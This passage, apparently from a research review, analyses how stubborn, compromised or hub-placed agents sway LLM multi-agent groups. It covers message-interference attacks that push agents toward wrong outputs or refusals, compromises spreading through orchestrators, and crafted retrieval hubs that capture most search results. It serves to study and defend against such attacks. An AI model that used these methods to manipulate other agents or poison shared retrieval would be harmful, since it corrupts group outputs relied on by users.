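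In the theoretical part of their paper, Abedini and colleagues also call the influence share the attack success rate. It can behave quite differently from the measured rate, because the influence share describes how far the average belief moves, while the measured rate counts changed answers. Suppose each leaf starts with a probability of 0.9 on the right answer, and a stubborn hub puts all its weight on a wrong one. If the leaves have a susceptibility of 0.4, each ends with 0.54 on the right answer and keeps it. If their susceptibility is 0.6, each ends with 0.36 and switches. The hub's influence share rises only from 0.50 to 0.67, but its measured success rate rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

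Priors and susceptibilities vary in a real group, so the jump is less sudden. But a 65 per cent success rate still does not mean that the hub determined 65 per cent of the group's final belief.

The percentages also depend on the ordinary agents' instructions. Abedini and colleagues report results for five of the models in one setting, where the stubborn agent was highly persuasive and the ordinary agents had medium stubbornness and persuasiveness. Averaged over the three positions, the success rate was 49 per cent for Ministral 3 14B, 22 per cent for Qwen3-235B, 19 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 10 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 and 9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. The mean is 22 per cent, compared with 41 per cent across all six models and all settings. That mean excludes Gemini 3 Flash, but even a 100 per cent success rate for Gemini would raise it only to 35 per cent. The order of the positions is therefore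 more dependable than the 65 per cent figure.

### How well the averaging rule fits

The agents in this experiment exchanged ordinary text and did not calculate anything with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Abedini and colleagues fitted the rule afterwards, choosing the weights that brought its predictions closest to the probabilities the agents had stated. They measured the fit with R², where 1 means the rule reproduces all the variation in the agents' beliefs.

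A rule with several adjustable weights can fit a discussion well without predicting anything, so the researchers also fitted the rule to beliefs up to round 7 and used it to forecast rounds 8 to 10. The table gives R² for both tests.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, all rounds | CommonsenseQA, forecast | ToolBench, all rounds | ToolBench, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.962 |
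| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.976 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.944 | 0.899 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.851 | 0.766 |

The typical error in the probabilities over all rounds was about 0.05 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.14 for Ministral 3 14B. In the forecasts, it was about 0.06 and 0.17, respectively. An error of 0.17 is large enough to put the wrong option first in a close case.

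The forecasts improved when the researchers adjusted the weights after each round. This suggests that the agents' weights change somewhat during a discussion, whereas the closed-form shares are computed with fixed weights.

The high forecast scores are less impressive because beliefs in these groups usually settle within ten rounds. If little changes after round 7, a forecast of no change might also score well. Both tests keep every agent in the same position, so they do not show whether the fitted weights still hold when the stubborn agent moves from a leaf to the hub.

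### Close to the final answer

A position can also be powerful because few steps separate it from the group's final answer. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, using a tree of six GPT-4o agents in which two parents each had two children. The children discussed a question in pairs and sent a summary to their parent. The two parents then discussed the summaries and settled on an answer.

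He and colleagues interfered with the messages that reached one agent, aiming for either a particular wrong output or a refusal to do the task. This is closer to persuading an agent than to occupying its position, since the agent could still resist. The researchers built the groups with two software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and gave them biology questions and programming problems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

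| Task and aim | AutoGen, child | AutoGen, parent | Camel, child | Camel, parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, particular output | 40.7 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 96.5 |
| Biology, refusal | 93.7 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 99.1 |
| Programming, particular output | 97.4 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.6 |
| Programming, refusal | 83.9 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 89.3 |

He and colleagues describe the parent's advantage in the top row as about 15 per cent, but it is 27 to 28 percentage points in their figures. The advantage almost disappears for a particular output in programming, where interfering with a child already succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. Their main list of results gives 48.7 instead of 68.2 for the Camel child in the top row. If 48.7 is correct, the parent's advantage there is 48 points.

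Messages in this tree travel only from child to parent, so the parent is not a hub that broadcasts to its children. But it has one more link than a child, so the comparison cannot completely separate the effect of extra links from the effect of being close to the final answer.

A clearer test used a fully connected group of three agents that spoke in a fixed order, after which another language model judged the discussion and gave the final answer. Every agent had the same links, but in biology, interference with the third speaker produced a particular wrong output 95.3 per cent of the time in AutoGen, compared with 43.9 per cent for the second speaker. In Camel the figures were 97.2 and 48.7 per cent. No agent speaks after the third, so the others have less chance to correct it. Speaking order cannot explain the results of Abedini and colleagues, whose agents all replied at the same time.

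An agent's job title can be a poor guide to its influence. He and colleagues also tested ChatDev, in which language models play the staff of a software company. Interfering with messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer never succeeded. Interfering with messages to the chief technology officer succeeded 45 to 56 per cent of the time, and with those to the programmer 60 to 69 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. Only these last two roles take part in the phase where ChatDev writes the code. He and colleagues think the fixed goals and outputs of each phase kept the other roles from affecting the coding phase.

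In MetaGPT, another simulated software company, work passes along a chain with no one to monitor or correct it. Interference succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time in every role, but it was not always more effective later in the chain. On two standard sets of programming problems, it succeeded less often with the engineer, who writes the code (75.7 and 80.4 per cent), than with the architect, who works earlier (98.3 and 99.2 per cent).

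### Orchestrators that catch workers' mistakes

So far the centre has looked like a weakness, but designers also use orchestrators to check the work of other agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets out the reasoning in a simple model. Several workers each do part of a task and make mistakes independently, and the whole result fails if any mistake survives. An orchestrator that reads all the work catches each mistake with probability d. If there are n workers and each goes wrong with probability p, then

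$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = 1-\big(1-p(1-d)\big)^n$$

If five workers each make a mistake 10 per cent of the time and nobody checks their work, the result fails 41 per cent of the time. If an orchestrator catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, the result fails only about 10 per cent of the time, about as often as a single unchecked worker. An orchestrator that catches no mistakes gives no protection, however central it is. This calculation leaves out the orchestrator's own mistakes.

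Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. In independent groups, agents worked separately and another component joined their results without comparing them. In decentralised groups, agents debated with one another. Centralised groups had an orchestrator, and hybrid groups had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between workers.

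| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the working record |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Error amplification estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, using the text that agents produce along the way. Its reduction from 17.2 to 4.4 may therefore be weaker evidence for orchestrators than it seems. The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent groups failed 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53 per cent of them.

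*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* mentions the same two figures next to its own bound on amplification, but the figures and the bound describe different things. The bound is a ratio of failure rates that cannot exceed the number of workers, and Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents.

Kim and colleagues also define a ratio of failure rates, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for groups with an orchestrator. In their statistical model of success, error amplification had no clear effect of its own (p = 0.66).

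The independent groups had no orchestrator and no checking of any kind, so their poor result does not show that checking has to happen at a centre. Decentralised groups solved slightly more tasks than centralised ones, but groups with an orchestrator made some kinds of mistake less often. Their rate of logical contradictions was 9.1 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent with debate and 16.8 per cent with independent agents. Their rate of leaving out information that the group had already established was 8.3 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent with debate and 24.1 per cent with independent agents.

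The value of an orchestrator also depends on whether the work divides easily. In financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions at the same time, centralised groups solved 63.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralised groups managed 28.2 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for a single agent.

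### Faulty workers and faulty coordinators

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested error containment more directly by making one agent produce mistakes. They ran six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with tasks in programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Two were chains, two were flat groups whose members talked to one another, and two were hierarchies in which a higher-level agent received the others' work.

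Average performance fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchies, 10.5 in the flat groups and 23.7 in the chains. The order was the same for both language models and for both ways of introducing mistakes. The exact size of the effect is less certain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the hierarchies under the two methods, which do not average to the 5.5 in its main results.

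In this comparison, though, Huang and colleagues made only workers faulty in both hierarchical systems. In one, a faulty debater argued with another debater before a judge. In the other, a solver was faulty and a critic gave the final result. The comparison therefore shows how well a sound coordinator, the judge or the critic, deals with a faulty worker, but not what a faulty coordinator would do.

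Some of the protection may also come from having more than one agent do the same work. Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher-level agent helps because it sees several versions of an answer. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, and later agents had no second version to compare it with. An orchestrator that gives each part of a task to a different worker might have the same problem, because it sees only one attempt at each part.

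In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues compared faults in agents that hand out tasks with faults in agents that carry them out. In Camel, programming performance was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. These results suggest that faults higher up do more harm, but each difference is only seven or eight problems in a set of 164. Neither system is one of the hierarchies, so this does not fill the gap in the main comparison.

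Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of imperfect orchestrator by mixing stronger and weaker models on web-browsing tasks. In all three companies' model families, groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, the group with strong workers and a weak orchestrator scored 0.42, while a group of only strong models scored 0.32.

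This doesn't show that a captured orchestrator would do little harm, because a stubborn orchestrator ignores its workers' output, however good it is, while a weak one can still accept good work and pass it on. Of these experiments, only the one by Abedini and colleagues puts a stubborn agent at the centre of a star, and the ordinary agents did worst in that arrangement.

### Errors that pass through the centre

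An orchestrator can spread an error that it did not make. When the stubborn agent in Abedini and colleagues' experiment sat at a leaf, only the hub received its messages directly. The hub was one of five ordinary agents, so the success rate could not have exceeded 20 per cent if the error had stopped there. The rate averaged 24 per cent, so other agents must have picked up the error through the hub, unless they switched by chance.

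The hub probably relayed more errors than this minimum. If it switched to a wrong answer on half of the questions, for example, it would account for only 10 of the 24 percentage points. The four other ordinary agents would account for the remaining 14, so each would have switched to a wrong answer on 17.5 per cent of the questions, on average, without reading a message from the stubborn agent.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found the same path in systems where an orchestrator assigns tasks. With four of the five models they tested, a compromise that began at one worker could reach another through the orchestrator.

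A hub can therefore block the errors it recognises and relay those it doesn't. A confident, well-argued mistake is harder to recognise than an obvious one. Huang and colleagues found that groups coped better with code that broke the rules of the programming language than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. In some systems, an obvious mistake even improved the final result, because another agent asked for a correction, which also removed older, unnoticed mistakes.

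### What groups of four to eight agents can show

Abedini and colleagues repeated their experiment with four, six and eight agents, including the stubborn one. Success rates generally fell as groups grew, but they fell less when the stubborn agent was at the hub. The closed-form influence shares also predict this difference. At a susceptibility of 0.6 and with equal attention, going from four agents to eight lowers a fully connected member's share from 0.50 to 0.28, but lowers a hub's share only from 0.70 to 0.65.

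This agreement covers a narrow range of group sizes and network shapes. The stubborn agent makes up a quarter of a group of four and an eighth of a group of eight, much larger shares than one agent in a population of thousands. No agent in a star is more than two steps from any other, so these experiments barely test how influence weakens with distance. They also cannot show which kind of centrality matters, because the centre of a star ranks highest on all the usual measures and the members of a fully connected group all rank equally.

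The fully connected group resisted the stubborn agent better than the star with a stubborn hub, but connecting every agent may be impractical in larger systems. In a fully connected group of six, each agent reads five messages a round, for a total of 30. In a group of 100, the total is 9,900. Kim and colleagues found that reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, and estimated that a group of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for a single agent. Under a fixed budget, this means each agent can do less reasoning of its own. Designers of larger systems therefore have a practical reason to route messages through hubs, although a network with a few links per agent would also reduce the number of messages. Abedini and colleagues did not test a network between the star and the fully connected group.

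The results also depend on the models used. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and He and colleagues used mainly GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The models in the other two comparisons are more recent but still date from early 2026 or before. He and colleagues found that groups of stronger models resisted interference better, but also that interference worked better when a stronger model carried it out. If models improve on both sides, the success rate of interference could therefore rise or fall.

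The tasks in the position experiment were also simpler than most work given to orchestrators. The agents chose from a short list of answers, and the hub only exchanged views with the leaves. It did not divide the work, decide which worker saw which information or write the final result. An orchestrator with these powers could mislead a group without persuading any worker, for example by leaving a correct result out of its summary. A success rate based on the workers' answers would not reflect this failure.

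## Large simulations built from measured language-model behaviour

Groups of four to eight agents cannot show how much hubs matter in a population of thousands, and live language models are too slow and expensive to run at that scale. Researchers can instead measure a model's responses once, store them in a table, and have thousands of simulated agents look them up. Two papers from October 2026 use this method with 10,000 agents, and their headline conclusions conflict. Passaro and colleagues conclude that stubborn agents overturn a convention most easily from the hubs. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, concludes that network shape explains almost nothing about where a population ends up.

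### Turning a language model into a table

An agent in the naming game remembers five encounters, each with four possible outcomes because both partners choose between two words. This gives 1,365 possible memories, counting the shorter ones at the start of the game. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) described each memory to a language model and recorded the probability that it would choose each word next. Under the rules in the prompt, a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Simulated agents that drew their words from these probabilities behaved much like live models playing the same game.

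Passaro and colleagues reuse these tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with eleven word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". They place the agents on four kinds of network. In the fully connected network, any two agents can meet. In the regular network, every agent has exactly four links. In the other two, every agent has at least four links and some have more. The number of links varies widely in one of these, where about half the agents have four or five and a few have as many as 100, and only slightly in the other.

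### How few stubborn agents can tip a convention

Passaro and colleagues test one share of stubborn agents at a time, running the simulation 200 times for each. Every run starts with every agent's memory full of successful encounters with one word. If the population switches in at least half of the runs, they try a smaller share. Otherwise they try a larger one. Each test halves the remaining range, so about seven tests narrow it to less than one percentage point.

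They repeated this search for every model and word pair, in both directions, with the stubborn agents on the best-connected, random or least-connected nodes. This gives 88 critical fractions for each placement on each of the two unequal networks. We can calculate the last column of the table from the networks' degree distributions.

| Network and placement | Median critical fraction | Mean critical fraction | Share of all link ends at the median |
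|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal, hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% | about 16% |
| Very unequal, random | 16.0% | 21.1% | 16% |
| Very unequal, low-degree | 34.9% | 36.6% | about 17% |
| Slightly unequal, hubs | 6.4% | 14.5% | about 13% |
| Slightly unequal, random | 12.8% | 19.0% | 13% |
| Slightly unequal, low-degree | 15.4% | 21.3% | about 13% |

In every condition, overturning a convention took no more stubborn agents when they were placed at hubs than when they were placed at random, and no more at random than at low-degree nodes. The mean numbers required are higher than the medians because a few conventions are extremely hard to overturn.

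The last column may explain why hubs are so effective. If the simulation picks links at random, an agent's share of the link ends is also its share of the places in encounters. At the median, stubborn agents tip the very unequal network once they fill about one in six of those places, with little difference between 260 hubs and 3,490 low-degree agents. Tipping the network therefore seems to take fewer hubs because each takes part in more encounters, not because of whom they connect. These networks join agents at random, though, so they have no separate communities for a hub to bridge.

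A control by Passaro and colleagues suggests the same. While a population without stubborn agents is still forming a convention, hubs usually reach a given rate of successful matches slightly before low-degree agents do. At a success rate of 80 per cent, this lead stayed almost the same when the researchers reshuffled all the links before every encounter, preserving only the number of links each agent had. They report no such control for stubborn agents.

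The advantage would probably be smaller if the simulation picked an agent first and then one of its neighbours, but Passaro and colleagues report results with that rule only for the formation of conventions. By their approximate formula, a typical hub in the very unequal network would take part in about five times as many encounters under this rule as an agent with four or five links, compared with about 12.6 times when the simulation picks links. The 260 hubs would fill about 9 per cent of the places in encounters instead of 16, so tipping the population would probably take more hubs.

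Even 260 hubs is a large number to capture. One captured hub was enough only where the convention was already very fragile. In six Llama word pairs, between 1 and 32 stubborn agents out of 10,000 overturned a convention on the word that the population did not favour.

### Differences between models

How firmly a population holds a word also depends on the model and the word. The table gives median critical fractions for random placement. A population's preferred word is the one it usually settles on in a fully connected network. The medians leave out a few Llama conventions that collapsed without any stubborn agents.

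| Model and word to overturn | Regular network | Very unequal network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, preferred | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4, preferred | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B, preferred | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, preferred | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
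| Llama 3.1 70B, other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for the less preferred words of QwQ-32B, a fully connected population is the hardest to tip. A safety test on a fully connected network would therefore make these populations look more robust than they are on a sparser one, and it could not detect any effect of where the stubborn agents sit. The relationship between connectivity and robustness reverses for Llama's preferred words and shows no clear trend for QwQ-32B's preferred words.

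Position makes little difference when a model strongly favours the existing word. For the pair "young" and "old" in QwQ-32B, switching the population from one word to the other requires 97.7 per cent of agents to be stubborn if they sit on the hubs of the very unequal network, 99.2 per cent if they are placed at random and 100 per cent if they sit on low-degree nodes. In the opposite direction, 0.2 per cent is enough for any placement. The difference between 3 and 35 per cent therefore summarises very mixed cases.

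Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found similar asymmetries in fully connected populations with other models and words. In one population based on a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of agents could switch the population from one emotion word to another, but the reverse switch took more than 63 per cent. For comparison, they cite a threshold of 25 per cent in controlled experiments with people and 10 to 40 per cent in theoretical models.

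They also tested attacks that first move a population to an intermediate word and then to the target. Such a detour can produce a change that no number of stubborn agents could achieve directly, but less than 10 per cent of the two-step routes reduce the total number of stubborn agents needed. The agents in Passaro and colleagues' study have only two words to choose from, so no detour is possible, and the study's critical fractions could overstate how safe a convention is in a system with more options.

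### Updates that leave the range of opinions

Dhayalkar studied probabilities instead of words, using eight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model saw a chat history that made it appear to have already stated how likely a claim was to be true. It then read another participant's estimate and gave an updated one. Dhayalkar calculated the updated estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible number, which avoids the noise of sampling one answer.

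Each model went through 8,820 exchanges, one for every combination of seven starting probabilities, seven peer estimates, four wordings of the peer's message and 45 claims. In another 315 exchanges, the model was asked to reconsider without seeing a peer's estimate. The total across eight models is 73,080 exchanges.

From each exchange we can work out the weight that the model appears to have given its peer. If the model starts at $x_i$, its peer says $x_j$ and the model moves to $x_i'$, the apparent weight is

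$$w = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

Suppose the model starts at 0.50 and the peer is at 0.80. If the model moves to 0.65, the weight is 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.86, it overshoots the peer and the weight is 1.2. If it moves away from the peer to 0.44, the weight is −0.2.

An averaging rule cannot produce the last two results, because its weights are never negative and add up to 1. Overshooting also needs a negative weight, since a weight of 1.2 on the peer leaves −0.2 for the model's own opinion, although Dhayalkar treats it as a milder problem that different parameters could solve. Rules in which people ignore opinions too far from their own have the same limit, since they still average the opinions that remain.

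Between 22 and 68 per cent of updates, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the two opinions. When the opinions differed by at least 0.30, the agent moved away from its peer in 5 to 24 per cent of exchanges.

These figures are strong evidence against the DeGroot rule but weaker evidence against the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, which Abedini and colleagues found to fit small groups well. Suppose the claim is a myth, and the model's prior from training is 0.10, but its stated opinion in the chat history is 0.50 and a peer's is 0.80. If the model averages the two stated opinions to get 0.65 and then gives half the weight to its prior, it ends at 0.375. It appears to move away from the peer, but only because the prior lowers its opinion more than the peer raises it.

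Dhayalkar's exchanges without a peer help to separate the two explanations because they show which way each model drifts on its own. Updates that left the range against this drift made up 38 per cent of the total for the smallest model, but only 4 to 13 per cent for the other seven. A pull towards the prior cannot easily explain these updates, so the Friedkin–Johnsen rule is still incomplete. Dhayalkar gives no such breakdown for updates that moved away from the peer.

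### Drift and the final average

Small drifts can add up over many exchanges. If each round raises the group's average by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 after thirty rounds, no matter how its members are connected. Populations of four of the eight models mostly came to believe two common myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. These models were Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4 billion.

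The real drift varies, though. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B drifted slightly downwards on false claims when Dhayalkar averaged over all starting points and peer estimates, but most of their simulated populations still ended up believing those claims. An average drift close to zero is therefore a poor guide to the outcome.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) offers some independent support. In its networks of 30 or 60 agents, the models' innate bias played the dominant role, although the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. Bias may weaken when agents respond to a whole group at once, whereas Dhayalkar's models saw one peer at a time. In the tests with 20 to 500 agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), bias tended to shrink as groups grew, while the pull of the majority stayed stable or increased slightly.

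To reach 10,000 agents, Dhayalkar turned each model's responses into a function that fills in the values between the measured points. In every round, each agent heard from one random neighbour and updated its belief. The simulations ran for 30 rounds on 27 networks, with three starting averages and with 0 to 10 per cent of agents stubborn. The stubborn agents kept their probability that the claim was true at 0.95, even when it was a myth.

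Dhayalkar described each network by its average number of links and its algebraic connectivity. Algebraic connectivity is a single number for the whole network, which is 0 if the network is in separate pieces and small if only a few links join large parts of it. After accounting for the starting average and the stubborn share, these two measures explained none of the remaining variation in the final average.

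Experiments with live models had similar results. Dhayalkar arranged groups of twelve agents in a ring, a star, a fully connected network and a network with a few shortcuts. Changing the network's shape moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. None of the agents was stubborn, so the experiments did not test the effect of a stubborn agent at the centre of the star.

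In classical averaging, connectivity is also a poor predictor of the final average. It determines how fast opinions converge, but if starting opinions are unrelated to position, a large group ends up near its starting average on almost any connected network. Dhayalkar's evidence against the theory is therefore the drift itself, and the lack of an effect from connectivity adds little to it.

### What ten per cent of stubborn agents did

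Making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15. It often prevented agreement, which Dhayalkar defined as a standard deviation of opinions below 0.12.

| Model | Runs that reached agreement, no stubborn agents | With 10% stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
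| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |

Part of this drop may come from including the stubborn agents in the calculation. Suppose all the ordinary agents agree on a value c, while a tenth of the population stays at 0.95. The standard deviation of the whole population is then 0.3 × (0.95 − c), which is above 0.12 whenever c is below 0.55. A population whose ordinary members all agree that a myth is false would therefore count as having no agreement. Dhayalkar does not say whether the calculation leaves the stubborn agents out. The table is consistent with including them, because agreement fell least in the two models whose ordinary agents tended to drift up towards 0.95 anyway.

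The shift of at most 0.15 is small compared with the shift under plain averaging. If ordinary agents start at 0.50, meet a stubborn agent one time in ten and always move halfway towards whomever they hear, the population's average reaches about 0.86 after 30 rounds. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with priors of 0.50 and a susceptibility of 0.6, the average settles at only about 0.60, so a shift of about 0.10 is normal for agents that keep returning to a prior. With the same susceptibility, a single stubborn agent at the centre of a large star still has an influence share of 0.6. A weak response to scattered stubborn agents is therefore little evidence of what one of them could do from a hub.

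In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), raising the share of stubborn agents from 5 to 40 per cent moved the majority's average opinion smoothly on every model. Ten per cent may therefore be too small to show how far stubborn agents can move a population. That system gives its language models an explicit rule for updating beliefs, so its agents may be easier to move than Dhayalkar's.

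### How far the results conflict

Dhayalkar varied the connectivity of whole networks and the number of stubborn agents, while Passaro and colleagues varied where the stubborn agents sat. Algebraic connectivity is a single number for a whole network, so it is the same whether a stubborn agent sits on a hub or a leaf. The title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* is therefore broader than what the simulations tested.

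Dhayalkar gives the stubborn agents' share of the population but not their positions, so they were probably placed at random. If so, 10 per cent is below the median critical fraction of 16 per cent that Passaro and colleagues found for random placement on their very unequal network, and most of their populations would not have tipped at that share either. But on the regular network, 10 per cent is above the median critical fraction for the less preferred words of GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama, so the number of stubborn agents can explain only part of the difference.

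The tasks differ too. The naming game rewards agents for matching, so each agent that switches gives its neighbours a better reason to switch, and a population can tip suddenly. Dhayalkar asked for calibrated estimates and did not reward agreement, so an agent that considers a myth false has no reason to endorse it just because others do. The number of rounds may also matter, since Passaro and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 and Dhayalkar stopped after 30.

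On whole networks without stubborn agents, the two papers partly agree. Passaro and colleagues found 42 combinations of model and word pair in which every run reached a convention on every network. In 40 of them, the same word usually won whatever the network. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. In one, with 10,000 agents, "she" always won in the fully connected network and "he" won 95 per cent of runs in the regular one. Sparse networks often slowed consensus, by a factor of up to twelve. Dhayalkar did not report the speed of consensus.

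Other work suggests that position still matters. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026) model an agent's influence as depending on both its position and how narrowly other agents focus their attention. In a simplified version of their model, a group pools its members' knowledge well only if attention is broad, links run both ways and every agent has the same number of links, which rules out networks with hubs.

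Both large simulations also assume that agents respond in the same way however many contacts they have. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this assumption by having a small Mistral model decide whether to share a political post. The model shared it at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were inaccurate, and the errors grew as that number became more unequal across the network. This may matter little in the naming game, where an agent meets one partner at a time, but an orchestrator that reads a hundred workers at once is closer to the situation Baumann and Starnini studied.

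### An experiment that would decide between them

A decisive experiment would give the same models both tasks on the same very unequal network, and change only the positions of the stubborn agents. The results of Passaro and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- no stubborn agents;
- 2.6 per cent of agents stubborn, at random positions;
- 2.6 per cent stubborn, on the hubs;
- 16 per cent stubborn, at random positions.

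The two groups of 2.6 per cent are the same size, so comparing them would show the effect of position. The 2.6 per cent on hubs and the 16 per cent placed at random have about the same share of the links, so comparing those would show whether hubs have any advantage beyond having more encounters. The researchers should repeat both comparisons with each rule for choosing who meets.

A second set of runs could change which agents are linked while keeping each agent's number of links and the stubborn agents' positions fixed. For example, the researchers could divide the network into two halves and swap the ends of links until only a few links connect the halves.

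The main outcome should be the change in ordinary agents' opinions, because including stubborn agents shifts the average and widens the spread even if they influence no one. The simulations should run until opinions settle, and results after 30 rounds should be reported separately. For the probability task, stubborn agents should defend true claims in some runs and false claims in others, because a model's own drift may help one side.

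If hubs do better than random positions in both tasks, Dhayalkar's conclusion holds for connectivity but not for position. If hubs do better only in the naming game, the reward for matching probably makes them more effective there. If position makes no difference in either task, Passaro and colleagues' result probably depends on details of their simulation.

The measured responses would have to cover agents with different numbers of contacts, which takes many queries. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million for each post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts. Researchers should also check some of the simulations against live agents, with a stubborn agent on a hub in some groups and on a low-degree node in others. Flint and colleagues checked their tables against live models, and Dhayalkar compared the fitted responses with live groups of twelve, but none of them moved a stubborn agent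 from one position to another. Testing newer models would also be useful, because the twelve models in these two papers are all several generations old.

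## Shared memory and widely retrieved documents as hubs

In the simulations described so far, researchers fixed in advance which agents could hear each other. Agents that read from a shared store have no fixed links to its contents. A search tool picks a few items for each query, so an item's audience depends on what the agents ask and how the tool compares their queries with the stored text. A document can therefore become a hub without anyone planning it.

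### How a search tool chooses what agents read

Many search tools rely on an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The tool compares a query q with an item d by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It returns the k items with the highest similarity, and the language model reads them along with its task.

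Suppose all the arrows lie on a flat page. Three documents point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and five queries point at 10, 30, 45, 60 and 80 degrees. The tool returns only the closest document for each query. The query at 30 degrees has a similarity of 0.97 to the middle document and 0.87 to the first, so the tool returns the middle one. It returns the middle document for three of the queries and each of the other two documents for one.

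Researchers write this count as $N_k$, the number of queries for which an item is among the top k results. With Q queries and n items, the average count is kQ/n, or 5/3 in the example. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) defines hubs as points with a large $N_k$ and measures hubness by the skewness of the counts. Skewness is 0 when the counts are symmetric around the average and grows when a few items have counts far above the rest.

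The flat page has two dimensions, but embeddings often have hundreds or thousands. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that the counts become more skewed and more unequal as the number of dimensions increases.

Natural hubs can take up nearly all the results. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test that ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages, with ten results per query. Those 69,800 results could not cover the whole collection, so at least 30 per cent of the passages would be missing under any method. With one embedding method, 97.45 per cent never appeared. The other 2,550 passages appeared 27 times each on average, compared with 0.7 for the whole collection. The method *HypRAG* proposes spread the results much more evenly, so hubness depends partly on the choice of embedding.

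### Natural hubs and crafted hubs

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, December 2024) shows that a hub made on purpose can be much larger than a natural one. The researchers used a search tool to match 25,000 captions to 5,000 images. Each image had five captions, so on average an image should come first for five. The strongest natural hub came first for 102 captions, while an image crafted using only 100 sample captions came first for 21,136, or about 85 per cent of all the captions.

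The crafted image usually ranked above the correct image because its average similarity to the captions was 0.392, while a caption's average similarity to its own image was only 0.311. The second figure is low because the embedding model places text and images in somewhat separate regions.

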